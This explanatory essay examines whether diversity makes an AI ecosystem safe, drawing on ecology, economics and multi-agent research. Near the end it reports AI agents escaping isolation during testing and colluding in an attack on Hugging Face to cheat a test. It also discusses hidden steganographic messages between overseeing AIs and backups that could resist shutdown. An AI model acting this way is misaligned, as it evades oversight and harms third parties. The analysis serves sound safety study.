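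Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly across 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlation between pairs of models was 2.1%. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model look wrong. Still, the result is close to the worked example, where a shared flaw meant that adding systems stopped helping at 5%.

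Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of the questions. When dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck. An ecosystem can't rely on this luck when it isn't given a list of options that includes the right answer.

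Even when one model is right, the others may outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. Chen found that three-model votes were on average less accurate than their best member. But when he chose models of similar quality, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 percentage points.

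Results from software are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models produced less than half the gain expected if they failed independently, and the gain depended mainly on which models the researchers combined. Different vendors often train on the same public text, build on the same models and test against the same benchmarks. A developer who relies on diversity for protection therefore has to measure how often the systems fail together on the task at hand, because this is hard to predict from a list of suppliers.

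### Similar ideas are a different problem

Models may also give similar responses when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Different models' responses to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

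That comparison exaggerates the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some excess similarity remained, because the original pairs passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

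When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the responses compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, though, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests, so it is unclear whether the models are unusually repetitive. Repetition matters if an ecosystem is meant to produce a wide range of ideas, but it is weak evidence about dangerous failures, because models that choose the same metaphor can still fail on different inputs.

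### One good algorithm shared by everyone

Sharing an algorithm can make people worse off even if nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second.

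With separate evaluators, the second firm takes the best remaining candidate from its own ranking. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in one is better on average than the second candidate in the other, under the conditions Kleinberg and Raghavan assume. The second firm therefore hires a better candidate on average by using a separate ranking than by continuing down the first firm's list. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

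Given both conditions, they prove that for any evaluator there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by using, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better if both kept their own evaluators. The firms can end up stuck with the algorithm, because neither gains by switching back alone.

The loss is modest in the paper's examples. With three candidates and one common kind of ranking error, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse when they share an algorithm than when they use separate evaluators. In an example with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under another standard model of ranking errors, and if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, everyone benefits from sharing it. The theorem shows that sharing an accurate algorithm can backfire, but it gives little reason to think that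 it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market.

A more common objection is that a shared algorithm will reject the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real résumés. When 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. So the firms often rejected the same applicants even though they used different models.

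Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter less than jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as many different algorithms do, because once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is first on the next firm's list. In a second simulation, where each firm filled one job, Kim and colleagues found that applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. The latest models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but the firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, because these were more accurate.

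Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several equally good algorithms can detect different strengths in a candidate, and unfamiliar types of candidate are more likely to get a chance. But a single product that combined the rankings of all these algorithms could do at least as well, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. Such a product would still expose all its users to any flaw in how it combines the rankings.

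## Whether a diverse ecosystem stays stable, and who persists in it

Systems that fail at different times protect one another only while they all remain in use. The members of an AI ecosystem affect each other's success, so trouble in one can spread, and a strong competitor can drive the rest out. Ecologists have studied both problems for about seventy years, and many of them at first believed that complexity brings stability. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* traces this belief to the 1950s, when Robert MacArthur argued that a food web is steadier if energy can flow up it by many paths, and Charles Elton pointed out that mathematical models with only one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously.

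### May's criterion

In 1972, Robert May challenged this belief with a model of a community whose members interact at random. Each species has a steady population and, if left alone, would return to it after a small disturbance. May then connected the species. S is the number of species, C is the share of pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction compared with the speed at which a species recovers alone. An interaction is as likely to help as to harm. A large community of this kind is almost certainly stable if

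σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side exceeds 1. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, 40 species give 0.4 × √4 = 0.8, which is stable, while 100 species give 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26, which is not.

The proof uses a table with one row and one column per species. Each entry is the effect of a small increase in the column's species on the growth of the row's species. The diagonal entries are −1 because each species would return to equilibrium on its own after a small disturbance. All small disturbances die away only if the table's eigenvalues all have negative real parts. For a large random table, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC), so once the radius exceeds 1, some eigenvalues have positive real parts and some disturbances grow.

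An unstable community doesn't necessarily collapse. It moves away from its current balance and may lose species on the way to another one.

Extra connections have the same effect as extra species. Suppose 100 kinds of AI agent each affect a tenth of the others, with σ = 0.2. The criterion gives 0.63. If the agents start using each other's tools so widely that each affects half of the others, it gives 1.41, even though no new kind of agent has joined. So an ecosystem with many members is harder to keep stable when they trade with and learn from each other than when they mostly ignore each other. Nobody has measured σ for AI systems, so we can't tell whether today's systems are above or below the stability threshold.

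May also found that grouping the interactions makes stability more likely. His model communities with 12 species and 15% of the possible interactions were almost never stable. When he concentrated the interactions within three separate groups of four species, 35% of the communities were stable.

The kind of interaction matters even more. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out separate criteria for several kinds, and *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives a fuller formula for competition. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, the formulas give these limits:

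| Interactions | Largest stable community |
|---|---|
| Predator and prey | about 473 species |
| Random | about 62 |
| Mutual help | about 32 |
| Competition | about 24 |
| Mixed competition and mutual help | about 23 |

The formulas are approximations for large communities, so the smaller limits are rough. The differences come from feedback. More deer feed more wolves, which then reduce the number of deer, so predators and prey correct each other's changes. But when one competitor gains, the other shrinks, which lets the first gain more. Species that help each other also amplify changes in either direction.

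AI companies and agents mostly compete or build on each other's work, and these interactions have the lowest limits for stability. Predation is the most stabilising kind of interaction, and its closest equivalent among AI systems may be a monitor rewarded for catching misbehaving systems, as in Brin's plan. Such a monitor would prosper when misbehaving systems multiplied, and would then reduce their number.

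### Why real food webs hold together

Rain forests and coral reefs persist with many species, so May's random communities must differ from real ones in some important way. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated the stability of 116 food webs from data on what each species eats and how much. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of pairs that interact or the spread of interaction strengths.

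Jacquet and colleagues then altered the webs to find out why. Real webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a bell curve, more complex webs became less stable, and complexity explained 64% of the differences in stability. In real webs, a predator's effect on its prey is also related to the prey's effect on the predator. When they removed this relationship, more complex webs were again less stable, but complexity explained only 20% of the differences.

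The finding about weak interactions seems to conflict with Allesina and Tang, who found that a large share of weak interactions made their predator-prey communities less stable. Jacquet and colleagues think the effect they found was strong because their webs were small. The webs had 6 to 54 species, few enough for a group of two to five species to dominate the result. They also had no data on how strongly each species limits its own numbers, one of the main sources of stability in May's model.

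The food webs that Jacquet and colleagues studied were also survivors, because communities that had already fallen apart could not be sampled. Their result shows that a diverse community can be stable if it has the right structure, but not that a newly assembled one will have that structure. An AI ecosystem would be new, and developers would keep adding members and connections before anyone knew whether the existing ecosystem was stable.

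### Steady totals, unsteady members

May's criterion concerns whether every population returns to its old level. People who depend on an ecosystem often care more about its total output, and here the evidence for diversity is much better. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, sowed 168 plots in Minnesota with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of prairie plant and weighed samples of the growth every year for ten years. They measured stability as

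stability = average yield / standard deviation of yield

Stability here is the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a plot that averages 200 grams with a standard deviation of 50 scores 4. The most diverse plots were about 70% more stable than plots with one species, but individual species were less stable in the more diverse plots.

Part of the explanation is averaging, as with a portfolio of shares. If the species have good and bad years at different times, their changes partly cancel out. Tilman and colleagues found that a species' variance rose with roughly the 1.6th power of its average biomass. If a fixed total is split equally between n species that vary independently, the variance of the total is then proportional to

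n × (1/n)^1.6 = n^−0.6

With 16 species, the standard deviation falls to about 44% of its level with one species, so stability more than doubles. The real plots gained less, perhaps because all the plants had the same weather and some species were much more common than others. The 16-species plots also produced 180% more biomass than single-species plots, which contributed to their stability because the measure is biomass divided by its variation.

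*Land use imperils plant and animal community stability through changes in asynchrony* reports the same pattern. A community's total abundance varied less from year to year than the abundance of its average species, by 27% for forest bats and 72% for grassland plants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect in plants mainly to averaging across species rather than to one species expanding when another declines. The benefit can take years to develop. *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (Wagg, Roscher and colleagues, 2022) describes a 17-year German experiment in which the benefit grew over the first decade and then seemed to level off. Diversity also made individual species less stable, but that effect had mostly faded by the end.

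Whether this is good news depends on one's position in the ecosystem. A hospital that needs some working AI system every day is like a farmer who needs hay and doesn't mind which grass it comes from. Having many systems protects the hospital when one fails, provided it can switch to another that doesn't share the fault. But a company that sells one of the systems, or a person who competes with them for work, is more like a single grass species, which can decline even when the total hay yield holds steady.

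### How competitors coexist

Averaging helps only as long as there are several species to average over. The standard model of competition, the Lotka-Volterra equations, shows when two species can persist together:

dN₁/dt = rN₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K)

dN₂/dt = rN₂(1 − (N₂ + αN₁)/K)

N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, r is their growth rate when resources are plentiful, and K is the number of either species that the environment can support when the other is absent. The competition coefficient α measures how much a member of the other species slows a species' growth, compared with another member of its own.

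Let K be 100 and α be 0.5. The populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 100, so both species settle at about 67. If α is 1.2, the two can balance at about 45 each, but the balance is unstable. Whichever species gets slightly ahead eventually drives the other to extinction and settles at 100.

When one species is rare and its rival numbers 100, the rare species grows at the rate r(1 − α). This is positive when α is 0.5, so the rare species recovers, and negative when α is 1.2, so it dies out. At 1.2, whichever species starts with more members wins, since the two are otherwise identical. Coexistence therefore requires each species to limit itself more than it limits its rival, which usually means that they depend on somewhat different resources.

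The ecologist David Tilman's R* rule predicts that when several species depend on the same limiting resource, the one that can grow at the lowest level of it will exclude the others. A theoretical biologist who writes on Substack as alexwasburne applies this rule to AI tools, with customers as the resource. He expects small, specialised models to win particular tasks because they need less computing power. That would preserve variety between tasks, but the rule still predicts only one winner per task.

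Nature contains many more competing species than these models predict, and theorists have proposed several explanations. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) notes that rock-paper-scissors cycles can preserve all the competitors while their populations rise and fall periodically. Such cycles also appeared in Core War, but they became rarer when programs had to face more past champions at once, so competition doesn't reliably produce them. In a model from *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026), any number of strongly competing species can coexist when conditions fluctuate across both space and time.

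*Diversity begets stability* (Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2024) models populations that grow less than proportionally with their biomass. Competitors then coexist, and more species make the community more stable. Critics replied in 2025 that each individual's growth rate in this model rises without limit as its species becomes rare, so no species can die out. With more realistic growth, competitors exclude each other again. For AI, the equivalent assumption would be that a failing product attracts customers ever faster as it loses them, which is not how software markets work.

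### Enemies that strike the commonest type

Predators and viruses can preserve variety among species that would otherwise drive each other out. In the 1960s, the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, took over the space, and the number of species he counted fell from 15 to 8.

Viruses of bacteria can do this more precisely, because many of them infect only certain strains. Suppose that a strain with population N has its own virus with population V:

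dN/dt = rN − φNV

dV/dt = βφNV − mV

Here r is the strain's growth rate, φ is the rate of infection, β is the number of new viruses from each infection, and m is the rate at which viruses decay. Setting both equations to zero gives

N = m/(βφ) and V = r/φ

The strain's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula for N. A strain that grows twice as fast supports twice as many viruses but becomes no more common, so it leaves resources for slower strains. Ecologists call this "killing the winner." In Ray's test in Tierra, parasites preserved more kinds of host, probably in a similar way.

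This protection depends on the enemy attacking common types more than rare ones. An enemy that attacks everything equally may wipe out the rare types first. Computer criminals tend to attack the most common systems, since one working attack on a popular operating system reaches the most victims. A rare AI model might therefore be safer than a popular one. But the popular model's owner can afford more security staff, and an attack developed against one language model often works on others. Attacks also preserve variety only by harming the systems most people use, and that harm outweighs the benefit if those systems run hospitals or power grids.

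Competition law is a milder version of the same mechanism, because a regulator that restrains the largest firm makes room for the others. But people have to enact and enforce it, so it is not the kind of safeguard Ridley expects to arise by itself.

### Niches in the AI market

In nature, a species that becomes common often limits its own growth, because it runs short of food and attracts its own diseases. A popular AI system can instead become cheaper and better as it spreads, because its developer divides the cost of training among more customers, learns from their use and attracts other companies to build tools for it. In the equations, the leader limits itself little, while its rivals lose the customers they need to pay for their next model. The result could resemble the case with α = 1.2, where a small early lead becomes a monopoly.

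So far, the market for language models has a small group of leaders. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, and these three alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. But the order changed quickly, since Menlo put OpenAI at 50% and Anthropic at 12% in 2023. By these estimates, OpenAI's early lead did not keep it in first place, although all the leading competitors were large companies or had large backers.

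Concentration is greater among hardware suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Rival models therefore depend on one supply chain, and a long interruption would hurt them all. But a shortage of processors can protect variety for a while, because a leader that runs out of computing capacity has to raise prices or turn customers away, and some of those customers will go to its rivals.

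Several niches should survive even in a concentrated market. A law firm may want a model that runs on its own machines, a phone needs a small one, and governments may insist on a domestic supplier. Openly released models help fill these niches because users can adapt them without paying for training from scratch. But many of the resulting products descend from the same few base models, so they vary less than the number of niches suggests. Anyone who wants a diverse AI ecosystem for safety will probably have to fund some of that diversity, as governments fund seed banks.

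### What happens to the humans

An ecosystem can remain productive while most of its original species disappear. After people introduced Nile perch to Lake Victoria in the 1950s, perhaps 200 species of native cichlid fish vanished, while the lake's total fish catch rose several-fold. The change would have looked like a success if judged only by total output. Humans are in the cichlids' position if AI systems compete with them for land, energy and income.

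Even if AI does every job better than people, people can still earn something by doing the jobs where their disadvantage is smallest, because AI's time is limited and has more valuable uses. This principle, comparative advantage, is economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will outcompete people, but it guarantees only that trade is possible, not that people will earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but this work no longer paid for their upkeep.

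Unlike horses, people own property, vote and control armies. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these protections could weaken without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread through human minds. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to human wishes. These losses of influence can reinforce each other. For example, citizens might try to use the government to correct the economy, but a government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its advice from AI systems depends less on its citizens.

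States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. Pensioners also show that a group can keep its income and influence after it stops working. However, they live among working relatives in a state that still needs human labour, and no society has yet had nearly everyone in their position. The disagreement is about whether laws and habits can preserve people's power long after the practical need for people has gone.

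Diversity does not obviously help here, and competition may make things worse, as it did for the two rival states in the Scientific American essay. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster. The essay advises people to stay economically relevant, but individual companies and workers can't do this alone if trying puts them at a competitive disadvantage. It also predicts that the immediate danger will come from hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations, because the human can bring a wish to dominate that the machines lack.

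### Joining instead of competing

People and AI might also stop being separate competitors. In a 2025 article, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argue that the two could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Two organisms merged this way more than a billion years ago, when one microbe began living inside another and the pair became the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a version of the merger in which humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the information hub.

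Separate partners have no reason to start reproducing as a unit, so Rainey looks for outside conditions that could force them to. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. The experimenters grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 mixtures and used samples of each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds because it grew slightly faster. When they chose the mixtures closest to yellow, an equal blend of red and green, both strains persisted. Selection between groups preserved a strain that competition within the groups would have eliminated, but the experimenters imposed that selection themselves.

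In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers three ways people and AI might come to share their fate. AI systems that do not reproduce could still influence which people have children. AI lineages that copy themselves could form partnerships with people. Or parents could pass on their AI systems to their children, so that each family's people and software evolve together. Only the last two would create a new individual, because in the first case the combination of human and AI does not reproduce.

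In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost much of their autonomy. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live outside the cell, whose nucleus controls them. Rainey warns that creating AI would not entitle people to the nucleus's controlling role, because selection favours whatever makes the combination succeed, regardless of which partner started it. Humans could end up essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried and calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the whole can be stable without each part being safe. A healthy body, for example, routinely kills its own cells when they are damaged or no longer needed.

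The family version would be slow. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, and developers now replace AI models within months, so the software would change many times before selection could act on a single generation of pairs. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) also points out that a combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single thinking individual.

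Companies could change much faster. Firms already vary and compete, but a successful firm does not normally produce close copies of itself. Rainey suggests that this would change if a firm's routines, training methods and decisions were part of a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new site and hire new people around it, and markets would then favour the systems that produced the most successful copies. Employees who followed the AI's instructions would tend to keep their jobs. Nobody would have to intend this, and Rainey thinks it could be hard to notice, because the AI would still look like a tool the company had bought.

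## AI agents that check one another

An AI ecosystem can be stable and productive and still contain an agent that harms people. Zenil's group expects the other agents to deal with it, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argued in PNAS Nexus in April 2026.

### The argument from the halting problem

The group's preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, outlines its proof that nobody can guarantee alignment. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any AI agent, whether its answers will eventually settle. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs the program in the background, keeps changing its answers while the program runs, and always gives the same answer once the program halts. Checking whether the agent's answers settle would then reveal whether the program halts. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this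 for every program, so the procedure for agents can't exist either.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on an agent designed to be as unpredictable as an arbitrary program, so it doesn't rule out guarantees about particular agents. A developer who cuts an agent off after 1,000 steps knows that it will halt, and much stronger guarantees are possible. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. They wrote it in C, a general-purpose language, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary C program halts.

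Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually halt or repeat itself. A checker could in principle find out which, but a real computer has far too many possible states for this to work in practice.

An agent can also settle on unsafe answers, such as recommending the same poison every time, or give safe answers that never settle, such as a new poem every day. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 applies more directly to questions about harmful output, but it too rules out only procedures that work for every program.

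The group may still be right that developers can't guarantee alignment. Nobody has defined "acts in line with human interests" with the precision of an operating-system specification, and nobody knows how to prove much about a network with billions of weights. Better methods might reduce these obstacles, but they couldn't remove one that came from the halting problem.

The preprint also draws opposite conclusions from the same theorem. In one passage, the group argues that the proof makes it impossible to steer an AI system, but in the conclusion they argue that the proof ensures people can steer AI systems, alone or with the help of other AIs, to counteract harmful ones. An undecidability theorem can't ensure that people have this ability.

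### Managed misalignment

Managed misalignment relies on designed variety among agents, which the group calls agentic neurodivergence. The agents differ in the objectives they pursue, not through random variation in their answers. Some might be fully aligned with human interests, others partly aligned because they put the environment or the economy first, and others unaligned because they pursue arbitrary goals.

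The group rejects central control but also calls the diversity "orchestrated". Somebody has to choose the objectives, decide how many agents of each kind to run, and presumably remove any that get out of control. The plan therefore needs a good deal of human control at the start, even if the agents later run without a controller.

### Ten debates about ethics

To test the plan, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions, on topics including universal basic income, genetic enhancement, euthanasia and factory farming. One question was how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The models took turns commenting, and the group analysed 1,029 comments.

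The researchers studied two groups of models. In the group they call proprietary, a human expert in AI ethics tried to provoke the models, for instance by questioning the intrinsic value of human life. In the other group, made up of open models, two of the models had this role. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI.

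| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provoker | One human | Two models |
| Clusters of similar comments | Up to 5 | More than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many |
| Most easily influenced | LLaMA | openchat |

The researchers conclude that the open models were more diverse and that this diversity makes an AI ecosystem more resilient. But the two groups differed in their models, in the number of provokers and in whether the provokers were human, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The researchers acknowledge that having two provokers probably contributed to the variety. Several of the open models, such as deepseek-coder and wizard-math, were specialised for programming or maths, so some of their variety may have come from difficulty with a debate on ethics.

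The preprint's classification of LLaMA as proprietary is odd too, since Meta releases the model's weights openly. The other models it calls proprietary include ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Grok-2 and Mistral. Its main text and supplement list different open models, so it is unclear which versions took part. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old by late-2026 standards, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, was small even for its time.

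### What the stability score measures

The group detects changes of opinion with an opinion stability index. Each comment after an agent's first in a debate gets a score:

OSI = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

The meaning score is the similarity between the comment and a weighted average of up to seven earlier comments. The complexity score is 1 minus the change in the text's estimated complexity since the previous comment, with the change measured as a fraction of the full range. The tone score is 1 minus the change in sentiment, where sentiment runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

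Suppose an agent keeps its opinion but turns from cheerful to gloomy and explains itself at greater length. It might score 0.9 for meaning and 0.6 for complexity. If its sentiment falls from 0.9 to −0.6, its tone score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and

OSI = 0.36 + 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.39

In the preprint's supplement, an index below 0.5 counts as a significant shift of opinion. If a second agent politely reversed its opinion in a comment of the same style, the comment might score 0.6 for meaning, because it is still about the same subject, 0.95 for complexity and 1 for tone. Its index would be about 0.83, so the reversal would go undetected.

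For the main analysis, the group set a separate threshold for each debate, at the median score minus half the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. If the scores are spread evenly around the median, this threshold equals the lower quartile, so about a quarter of the comments fall below it however stable the debate was, unless the group's fixed limits of 0.3 and 0.7 apply.

The method also attributes changes to provokers rather easily. One of its two tests scores how soon a comment follows a provoker's and how similar the two are in meaning, then counts an average above 0.6 as influence. In a debate of 50 comments, the comment right after a provoker's scores about 0.8 for time, so it passes with a similarity just over 0.4, which two comments on the same question could easily have. With two provokers, more comments come right after a provoker's, so more can pass this way.

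The index may still pick up real differences between the groups, but even a perfect measure of opinion would not show that the agents make each other safer. The paper's methods describe a setting with resources, shared tasks and the potential for conflict, while its results concern only what the agents wrote. No agent could seize anything from another or harm anyone. The researchers inferred resilience from the variety of the comments, without measuring whether the other agents could stop a dangerous one or how quickly they recovered from it.

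### Openness helps correction and corruption

The debates contain more evidence of misaligned agents corrupting others than of others correcting them. The misaligned agents were the provokers, and other open models often agreed with them, especially Qwen and dolphin-phi. Several models objected to TinyLlama's proposals, which is some sign of agents checking one another, but few objected to Mistral-OpenOrca. No agent had the job of persuading a misaligned one to change its position.

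Being easy to influence works in both directions. Suppose that in each round of discussion, 2% of the well-behaved agents turn bad and 6% of the badly behaved ones reform. The share of badly behaved agents eventually settles at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06) = 25%

If every agent becomes twice as easy to persuade, the rates rise to 4% and 12%. The share still settles at 25%, but sooner. It falls only if good arguments become more persuasive relative to bad ones, or if the agents that make good arguments speak more often.

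In the short run, the best degree of openness depends on how the group starts. Stubborn agents stay good for longer if they begin well, but they also take longer to reform if they begin badly. The preprint warns of this second problem in proprietary models, whose guardrails (the training and rules that keep them from giving harmful answers) could also make a misaligned model harder to correct.

The group considers human misuse the main danger because it doubts that AI will develop harmful intentions of its own. If misuse is the main danger, openness to influence is a weakness, because criminals can exploit it as easily as reformers can.

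### When rivals restrain each other

The hope that rivals will restrain each other is older than AI. James Madison argued in 1788 that ambition must counteract ambition, and the American constitution gives Congress, the president and the courts ways to block one another. Among countries, the same idea is called the balance of power, in which countries combine against one that becomes threatening.

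This works best if the rivals are about equally strong. If ten agents are equal, an aggressor faces nine times its strength when the others unite. But if one agent is ten times as strong as each of the others, it is stronger than all nine combined. Brin proposes AIs of roughly equal strength, but that balance would be hard to maintain because an AI system can become stronger within days by running more copies on more processors.

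The rivals' interests also have to be opposed, not just different. A monitor rewarded for exposing theft has a reason to stop a thief, but an agent with an unrelated goal may not care, or may want a share of the money. To punish misconduct, agents also have to detect it before the offender becomes too strong to stop.

Finally, striking first must bring no great advantage. Suppose two agents can divide a resource worth 100 equally, or fight over all of it at a cost of 20 each. An agent that wins with probability p expects to gain

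100p − 20

If each agent is equally likely to win a fight, each expects 30 from it, less than the 50 from sharing, so neither attacks. But if whoever strikes first wins 75% of the time, the attacker expects 55 and the victim 5. Each agent then has a reason to attack, and another to attack first.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced this danger with submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack. The equivalent for an AI system would be backups that no rival can reach. But a system that can survive any attack by its rivals might also survive people's attempts to switch it off.

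A balance of power among strong parties doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland. AI systems could similarly settle their disputes at humans' expense.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can fail even if each agent works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

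Diversity can make it harder for AI agents to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, their conflicting habits kept them from clearing a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating.

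According to the report, conflict may instead get worse as agents become more capable. Even agents that faithfully serve their users can clash when those users' interests conflict. The report describes an experiment in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In related experiments, when one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more themselves, a kind of mutual checking that speeds up the collapse.

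Managed misalignment gives agents different goals on purpose, so it accepts a greater risk of conflict in return for less collusion. The second half of this bargain has some basis in economics. Suppose two sellers agree to keep prices high, and each earns 10 a month. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 for one month, after which the agreement collapses and both earn 4. Let δ be how much a seller values a unit of next month's profit compared with this month's. The seller keeps to the agreement if

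10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least 0.57. Two patient sellers with a δ of 0.9 can collude, but if one of them has a δ of 0.5, it undercuts the other. The agreement fails because of impatience rather than difference itself, since two equally impatient sellers wouldn't collude either. But a varied group is more likely to include a seller impatient enough to undercut the others. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies collusion between AI pricing agents by comparing identical pairs with pairs that differ in patience or access to data.

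Collusion matters for safety because many plans rely on one AI system to oversee another. The two might cooperate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text (steganography), which a human reader would probably miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a survey of remedies borrowed from human institutions, including penalties, audits and leniency for whistleblowers. But penalties have little effect on an agent that can continue under another name or as a new copy, which is a good reason for the registered identities in Brin's plan.

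### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

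Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

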